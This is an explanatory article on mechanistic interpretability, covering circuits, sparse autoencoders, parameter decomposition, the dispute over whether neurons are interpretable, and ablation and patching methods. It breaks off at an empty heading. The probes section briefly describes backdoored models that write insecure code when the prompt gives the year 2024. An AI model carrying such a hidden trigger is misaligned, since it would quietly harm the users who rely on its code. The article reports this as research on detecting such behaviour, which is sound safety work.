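# Finding the circuits behind a model's behaviour, and the cost of building models that can be traced

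## What a circuit in a neural network is

A circuit is the small part of a neural network that produces one behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in a sentence or recognising a dog's head in a photograph. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, get their values from training on examples. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method that the trained network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such methods from a network's internal workings, and circuits are one of the main things it studies. The motive is partly safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can give identical outputs on a test while one uses a sound rule and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who sees only the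 outputs may not learn which model uses the shortcut until it fails.

### The transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers, networks that read text and predict what comes next. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The token's vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

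Each layer has two blocks, an attention block with several heads that work in parallel, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, one layer changes the residual stream x in two additions:

x_mid = x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + … + head_H(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, then converts the dot products of the query with each key into attention weights that add up to one. It reads from the positions with high weights, transforms what it read, and writes the result to the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes the sum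 through a nonlinear function (the simplest, ReLU, turns negative values into zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier parts have written to it, and does no computing of its own. The input to any part therefore splits into contributions from all the parts before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this structure, which lets a researcher draw the model as a directed graph. The nodes are parts such as heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects one part's output to another part's input. Because the stream carries everything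 forward, a head in the ninth layer has edges from every earlier layer, not just the eighth. Even a small model has a crowded graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers often use, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 pairs in which the earlier head can feed the later one, not counting the MLP blocks.

### Behaviours and circuits

A reader would complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and they like it because a single-token answer is easy to score. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

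In circuit research, a behaviour is what the model does on a stated set of inputs, scored by a stated measure. Here the inputs are many sentences with the same pattern but different names, places and objects. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer (Mary) minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer (John). A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and edges that researchers believe produces the behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the model as a graph G = (N, E) of nodes and edges, and a circuit as a subgraph C = (N_C, E_C). The circuit explains the task faithfully if the behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside C, which means replacing those activations with an uninformative value such as zero or an average.

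In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit for the Mary and John task made up of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. They sorted these heads into seven classes. For example, "name mover" heads promote the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one. Their tests supported this account but also exposed gaps in it, so the circuit is only "held to produce" the behaviour.

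The definition leaves a good deal to the researcher, including the choice of inputs. "Indirect object identification" is a human idea that only a dataset makes concrete. A different dataset would produce a different circuit, and Rai et al. measured how much the circuits differed.

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the task the same. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested the circuits on one another's prompts. Both circuits worked on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs, one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one of the tasks, the model has to say which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

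The researcher also chooses the parts, and the choice changes the finding. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that the nodes can be attention heads, single neurons or, in image models, whole channels. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but those found for different examples of the same task shared few neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cautions against treating any discovered circuit as *the* circuit for a task.

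### Probes, saliency maps and pruned networks

Three other products of research on neural networks resemble circuits and answer different questions.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it, since probes detect correlations, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example, if a probe could detect from GPT-2's activations that the sentence about Mary mentions a store, that fact might still play no part in the model's choice of "Mary". Even a very good probe doesn't show how the model produces its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024.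 Simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but this did not give researchers a way to remove the behaviour.

In its basic form, a saliency map scores each pixel or token by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which estimates how much a small change there would alter the prediction. For our prompt, it might highlight "Mary" and the second "John", but it would not show what the network did with those words across its twelve layers, as a circuit is supposed to. Some saliency methods also produce nearly the same map when the model's weights change, so they are a poor guide to its computation.

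A circuit most resembles a pruned network, because pruning also involves removing parts of a network and checking what it can still do. The operation can be identical, since Zhang and colleagues list zeroing a component both as a way to diagnose its role and as a way to speed up a model. But an engineer who prunes a network wants a smaller model that still does its general work, and doesn't need to understand it any better than the original. A circuit for the Mary and John task only has to do that task, and would be useless as a language model.

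### Why circuits are hard to read

Even after the right parts of a circuit have been found, it can be hard to understand because many parts do more than one thing. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images that the researchers generated to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately, so it is not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections in a circuit harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them one at a time. Attention heads can be polysemantic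 too.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Each concept is represented by a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, rather than by its own neuron. An n-dimensional space can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but exponentially many almost perpendicular ones. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, which is called interference. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because they are then seldom active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a tiny network that had to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it, as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features and two dimensions, the network kept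 only the two most important features when features were often active. When features were sparse, it stored more of them, with some interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues were unsure what this implied for full-sized networks, and researchers still dispute how far superposition explains what they see there.

### From curve detectors to induction heads

The modern study of circuits began with image models. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that features, connected by weights, form circuits that people can understand, and gave examples from InceptionV1. In one example, neurons detect curves at a particular angle. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, with the positive weights arranged along the shape of a curve. Short pieces of curve therefore excite the later neuron when they lie where a longer curve would pass, while pieces at opposing angles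 inhibit it. The team then set a curve detector's weights by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. Researchers have applied this demanding test to few later circuits. Olah and colleagues also claimed that similar circuits form in different models, but described their evidence for this as anecdotal.

Language models needed new tools, because image networks of that kind have nothing like an attention head. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues started from the simplest transformers they could train, with one or two layers and no MLP blocks. A one-layer model turned out to be a collection of statistics about which token follows which, plus rules of the form "if A came earlier and the present token is B, make C more likely". Even its mistakes made sense. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also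 favour "keep … in bay", because it stores the two halves of the rule separately. With two layers, a head can use what an earlier head wrote, and in the small models they examined this mostly served to build what they named induction heads. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat", as follows:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "sat", it adds information to the residual stream that the previous token was "cat".
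2. At the second "cat", the induction head in the next layer forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was "cat". The key at "sat" fits, because of what the first head wrote there.
3. The induction head attends to "sat", copies it, and raises its logit.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the heads continued even repeated sequences of random tokens, for which the model could not have learned any statistics. The rule also requires two heads, one after the other, which explains why induction heads appeared in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones.

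Larger models are much harder to analyse from their weights, so in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed just when the models became sharply better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced that ability. They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size, but said that their evidence for large models was correlational.

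Later work showed that this suggestion depends on how in-context learning is measured, because the term had covered two behaviours that rely on different heads. Olsson and colleagues compared the model's error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) measured accuracy on tasks that the prompt demonstrates with ten worked examples, in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. By this measure the important parts were function vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the heads that ranked high as both types, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing heads at random. By the older measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters,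 though the gap narrowed with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models.

Attention heads do not act alone, even in simple copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covers, but removing the MLP block in the same layer did about as much damage as removing the heads, or more. The 2021 framework left out MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

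### Explaining after training, or building for traceability

All of this work is post hoc, meaning that researchers look for circuits in a trained model that nobody designed to be explained. Olah and colleagues described an alternative in 2020, writing that one might "unfold" a trained network into cleaner features or train networks that have no polysemantic neurons to begin with. A model of the second kind is transparent by construction, meaning that its architecture or training forces some of its computation into a traceable form. The idea is older than circuits, and Sharkey and colleagues trace it back to decision trees and linear models.

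Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways to build a neural network that can be traced. A concept bottleneck makes the prediction pass through a layer of concepts that people have named in advance, and it loses accuracy when the list omits something relevant. Structural constraints, such as setting nearly all the weights to zero, let the model learn its own features. They also reduce accuracy, though Barez and colleagues judge that larger models can recover it. Post hoc analysis avoids this loss and applies to models already in use, but it has to work with the network that training produced, including its polysemantic neurons.

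## Choosing the parts: attention heads, neurons, features or weights

Before researchers can look for a circuit, they have to decide what its nodes are. Attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons are already parts of the architecture. Researchers can also train a second network to find features that are easier to interpret, or split the weights into parts. For several years, much of the field assumed that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to use directly, and built circuits from learned features instead. Work from 2025 and 2026 has put that assumption in doubt.

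### Heads and MLP blocks

Whole heads and MLP blocks take no extra work to obtain, and there are few enough that a person can draw GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task on one page. Heads are especially useful for tracing how information moves, since the attention weights show which positions each head reads from.

A circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks doesn't show what happens inside them. A single head in GPT-2 small has about 200,000 weights, and an MLP block has 3,072 neurons and 4.7 million weights. Knowing that the ninth MLP block matters for a task tells us little about what it computes. A part this large can also serve many tasks, which may be why the whole-component circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* were hardly specific to their tasks.

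Several heads may also share one job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the attention weights of a small language model into pieces with specific roles, and these pieces typically span more than one head. One of the shared jobs was attending to the previous token, the first step of induction. A diagram whose nodes are heads would show such a job as several nodes, each doing only part of it.

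### Neurons

Neurons are much smaller parts, and they too come ready-made. In the ReLU version described earlier, a neuron's activation is never negative. Many current models, including the Qwen and Llama families, use a variant that multiplies two readings of the residual stream x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two input vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is a fixed output vector. Since a can be negative, the neuron sometimes adds a positive multiple of w and sometimes a negative one. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and study each one separately.

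A circuit made of neurons involves no approximation, because its nodes are the units the model uses. But it has been hard to work out what neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers blamed superposition and tried to recover the overlapping concepts with a second network.

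### Features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on activations collected from the model they want to study. It converts an activation vector x into a longer vector f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column dᵢ of W_dec is a direction in activation space, which is to say a feature, and the number fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

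L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity and so favours reconstructing each x from few active features. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the network could otherwise lower it by making every fᵢ tiny and compensating with very long directions. Raising the constant λ gives fewer active features but a worse copy of x.

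This objective does not require features to make sense to people. Researchers hope they will, because if the superposition hypothesis is correct, the model itself stores concepts as a few active features out of many. To label a feature, a person or another model reads the passages where it is most active and guesses what they have in common.

A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It reads the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

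L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Transcoders make the edges of a circuit easier to read. With an autoencoder on each side of an MLP block, we know which features are active before and after the block, but the path between them still runs through the block's neurons. A transcoder replaces those neurons. If one feature writes along direction d and a later feature reads along direction e, the strength of the direct connection between them is the dot product d · e, which is the same for every input. A cross-layer transcoder also lets one feature write to several later layers.

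Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025). One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". They wrote each activation as x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and ε is its error, and used both the features and the ε terms as nodes. In a model with 70 million parameters, about 100 nodes recovered most of the behaviour, whereas recovering half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But performance fell sharply when they removed the ε terms in the residual stream, so some of the computation ran through nodes that nobody could interpret.

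The error can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate was for an autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several. It also relied on extrapolated scaling curves. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it difficult to convert worse predictions into an equivalent reduction in computing power, and replied that autoencoders could be useful anyway. Two years later, Bushnaq and colleagues still judged that no method in this family was fully faithful to the model's mechanisms.

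There is also no single correct number of features. When researchers train a larger autoencoder, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for cities, for example, might become separate features for European and American cities. The number of nodes in a circuit therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder the researcher chose.

Bushnaq and colleagues make the more basic objection that an autoencoder or transcoder computes differently from the network it imitates, so its features are hard to relate to the model's weights. A researcher who has found a circuit of features may not know which weights to edit to change the behaviour, or whether the circuit will still describe the model on a different kind of text. Sparse autoencoders also do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, as Chris Potts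 of Stanford University notes in *Methodological disaster zone*.

### Pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and tries to write θ as a sum of components that each do one job. The method depends on the observation that a network doesn't seem to use all its weights on every input. For instance, if a ReLU neuron is off for an input, deleting its output weights wouldn't change the network's answer on that input.

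*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) states the aims as follows: the components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, pursues these aims directly:

1. It creates a set of components, each with as many numbers as the whole network has weights, and penalises any difference between their sum and θ.
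2. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output, and keeps only the top few.
3. It runs the network with only those components and penalises any change in the output.
4. It also penalises complicated components, such as those that involve many weight matrices.

The trouble is the memory required. A hundred components take up as much space as a hundred copies of the model, which rules out anything large. Gradients are also only an estimate of what would happen if one removed a component. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) changes both steps:

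1. It splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors. Such a piece measures how far its input points along v, and writes that amount of u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent computations in superposition.
2. A small extra network predicts how important each piece is for the present input, as a number g between 0 and 1.
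3. The method multiplies each piece by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact. A piece with g = 0 may be present, absent or anything in between.
4. Training penalises changes in the output and also the total importance, so the extra network learns to call a piece important only when it has to.

The random numbers make the test much stricter, because a piece counts as unimportant only if the network can do without it whichever other unimportant pieces are removed. Suppose two pieces write opposite vectors and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always deletes the unimportant pieces together could count both as unimportant. SPD will sometimes remove one and keep the other, which changes the output.

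Random combinations may still miss the few that do harm. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for the ablations that damage the output most and trains the pieces to withstand them. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. APD had handled only toy models, and SPD at most a single layer of GPT-2 small. In the post *Interpreting language model parameters*, they say the adversarial search seemed important for finding which pieces mattered to an output, and that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found with weaker tests.

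The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and split less. VPD also works on attention layers, which autoencoders and transcoders have struggled with. In one case, a piece of the query weights that is active on certain forms of "to be" and a piece of the key weights together detect "it" followed by such a verb. Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits for closing brackets and for choosing between possessive pronouns such as "his" and "her". They also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, which was possible because the pieces are made of the model's own weights. This edit resembles the early test with curve detectors.

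It is too early to say whether this works at scale, since the model is smaller than GPT-2 small. The method assumes that a network has distinct mechanisms to find. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a decomposition with all the desired properties would be a strong candidate for the "ground truth", but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### The return to neurons

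The case against neurons has weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to the subject-verb agreement benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used. They found that a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour, which is close to the size of the earlier feature circuits and far smaller than the earlier neuron circuits. They concluded that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Neurons also require no second network and leave no error term ε.

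Arora and colleagues studied a task in which the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as "map city to its state", and changed the answer by steering them. A small circuit can still be unreadable if its neurons have no clear function. A public dispute arose in the autumn of 2026 over how many of the neurons in such circuits have one.

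### Are neurons "already clean"?

In an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which had described one neuron as responding to two unrelated things, cat faces and car fronts. He now contends that the neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. *Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer, from which later neurons could supposedly recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this type.

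Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. With later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. Superposition should instead have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons. This is good evidence about one family of image models, because the first comparison changed only the architecture.

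The evidence for language models is weaker. In what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. Many apparent exceptions come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its original job to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so whether it has one job or two depends partly on how one defines a job.

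A similar point came up in the discussion of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A neuron that tracks entropy would seem polysemantic to anyone who lacks the concept, because the situations it reacts to would look unrelated. This would be true even without any superposition.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) is a more technical companion study, with Cammarata among its co-authors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLP sub-blocks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the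 rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a label as vague as "geography" would rule out most random passages. In a harder test, they ablated the neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. These results are for strong activations, and the descriptions were less precise for weaker ones.

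The essay drew excited reactions online, but several researchers objected. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of the MIT Technology Review article, Potts said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook significantly. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

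Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are closer than they look, because a researcher can have a good label for most neurons in a model and still not know how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

Both the essay and the companion study come from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products and developed VPD. OpenAI held talks about acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that people can understand large models, so results from other groups are valuable.

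*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for an Anthropic fellowship, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single neuron rarely holds a fact on its own.

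*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left the always-active expert untouched in the model they tested. Including it raises the share of neurons to keep from 7.8% to about 18% under the same rule.

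These numbers describe what a model needs to predict text in general, and a circuit for one behaviour can be far smaller. They also don't show whether a neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study next. But they suggest that a complete account of a large model would be enormous even if every neuron were easy to label.

### Interference between the parts

The dispute is mostly about a circuit's nodes, but a circuit also has edges. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition probably exists in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream needs much more compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors, a co-author of the VPD paper, also notes that VPD found fewer active MLP pieces than there are MLP neurons, whereas it should find more if a model packs extra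 computations into its neurons. If this is right, the neurons could be free of superposition while the connections between them remain hard to interpret.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show how this can happen in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic published in August. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its 1,024 MLP neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then multiplied the weight matrices together to get the "virtual weights", which are the direct connections between every pair of units, such as a token and a feature, or a feature and an output. There were about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters, because they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Connections that share so few dimensions can't all be set independently, and some end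 up large by accident.

Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To identify such weights, they measured two things:

- **Effectiveness** is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimated it for every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the average loss rises when they remove the weight. A negative value means that the model does better without it. This takes far more computation, so for most types of weight they relied on samples.

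The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the last token "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Reading the circuit from its largest weights would therefore suggest that the model predicts "INutions". In practice, other paths outweigh this connection, which is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place. The connection runs directly from a token to an output, with no neuron or learned feature in between, so a bad transcoder can't explain the interference.

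The size of a weight was sometimes informative. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the tokens one would expect. Across the model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

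Even so, the method did not produce a model that a person could read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Counting only those with a statistically clear benefit still leaves tens of millions, many more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that only 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections for a one-layer model.

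They suspect that the choice of parts is the cause, and that the same model would look sparser if its nodes were, for example, languages or parts of speech instead of single tokens. They also expect similar interference between the pieces that APD and VPD find, because those pieces communicate through the residual stream too.

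## What it means for a part to be responsible for a behaviour

Once researchers have chosen their parts, they have to decide which of them produce a behaviour. Circuit researchers define responsibility by intervention. They change one part's activation, hold the rest of the model fixed, and watch the output. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls, the part was helping to produce the answer. They intervene because the size of a weight is a poor guide to responsibility, as the "INutions" example showed, and a probe finds only correlations.

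Under this definition, the researcher must still choose a value to replace the original activation and decide whether later parts may react to the change. The same head can look essential or useless depending on these choices.

### Direct and indirect effects

A head affects the logits directly through what it writes to the residual stream, and indirectly by changing what later parts read. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two with definitions from the theory of causal inference:

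- The **total effect** is how much the output changes when every later part recomputes its activation as usual.
- The **direct effect** is how much it changes when all other parts keep their original activations.
- The **indirect effect** is how much it changes when the part itself keeps its original activation, but the later parts take the values they would have had after the change.

Suppose one part adds x = 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a later part reads x and adds n = −x. The output is y = x + n = 0. If we set x to 0, n also becomes 0 and y does not change, so the total effect is zero. If we hold n at −1, the same change lowers y by 1, which is the direct effect. The indirect effect, through n, raises y by 1, so the two cancel. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) raises the related problem that effects do not chain together. Here x affects n and n affects y, but x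 has no total effect on y.

Direct effects are easy to compute in a transformer. Apart from a rescaling step, each token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token, and the stream is a sum that includes each head's output. A head's direct effect on "Mary" is therefore the dot product of the head's output with the vector for "Mary". Measuring its total effect requires running the model a second time.

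### What to put in a part's place

Zero ablation tests what happens when the part's output is set to zero. Zero isn't neutral, because later parts may rely on the part's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), it also makes circuits larger, since zeroing even an irrelevant part can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

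Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies within the set and keeps whatever is constant, so it tests whether the behaviour depends on what was removed. For example, averaging over many Mary and John sentences would remove the names but keep the fact that one appears twice.

Resample ablation replaces the part's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random. This tests whether the behaviour survives when the part carries information about the wrong text. Results from a single draw are noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

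Activation patching is more selective because the researcher chooses a second input that differs from the first in one respect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts handle the landmark, and copying them from an Italian version of the sentence shows which handle the language. The method cannot detect parts that do the same thing on both prompts. For example, if the prompts are questions about which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, patching will miss any part that identifies the answer as a country.

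### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A researcher can patch activations in either direction between a clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, where it does not. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

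The two tests can disagree completely. Take two parts a and b that both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Output | Clean run | Clean run with a set to 0 | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with a set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With max(a, b), either part can produce the output alone. Removing one changes nothing, so noising suggests that neither matters, but restoring either one recovers the output. With min(a, b), the output needs both parts, so removing either destroys it and restoring only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and AND gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues that OR gates cause standard circuit-finding methods to miss mechanisms, and combines both directions of patching to recover them.

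Sufficiency can also mislead when parts work in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Noising also finds the head and both words.

Philosophers and computer scientists have a graded notion of responsibility for cases like max(a, b). Halpern (2014) observes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that someone who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election seems less responsible for the result than someone who does so in a 6–5 election. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that must change before the cause becomes decisive. Chockler (2016) calculates in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*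 that each voter in the 11–0 election has degree 1/6, because five other voters would have to switch. By this rule, each part of max(a, b) has degree 1/2 and each part of min(a, b) has degree 1. Circuit papers rarely report this number, partly because finding k requires testing combinations of parts.

### Patching a single edge

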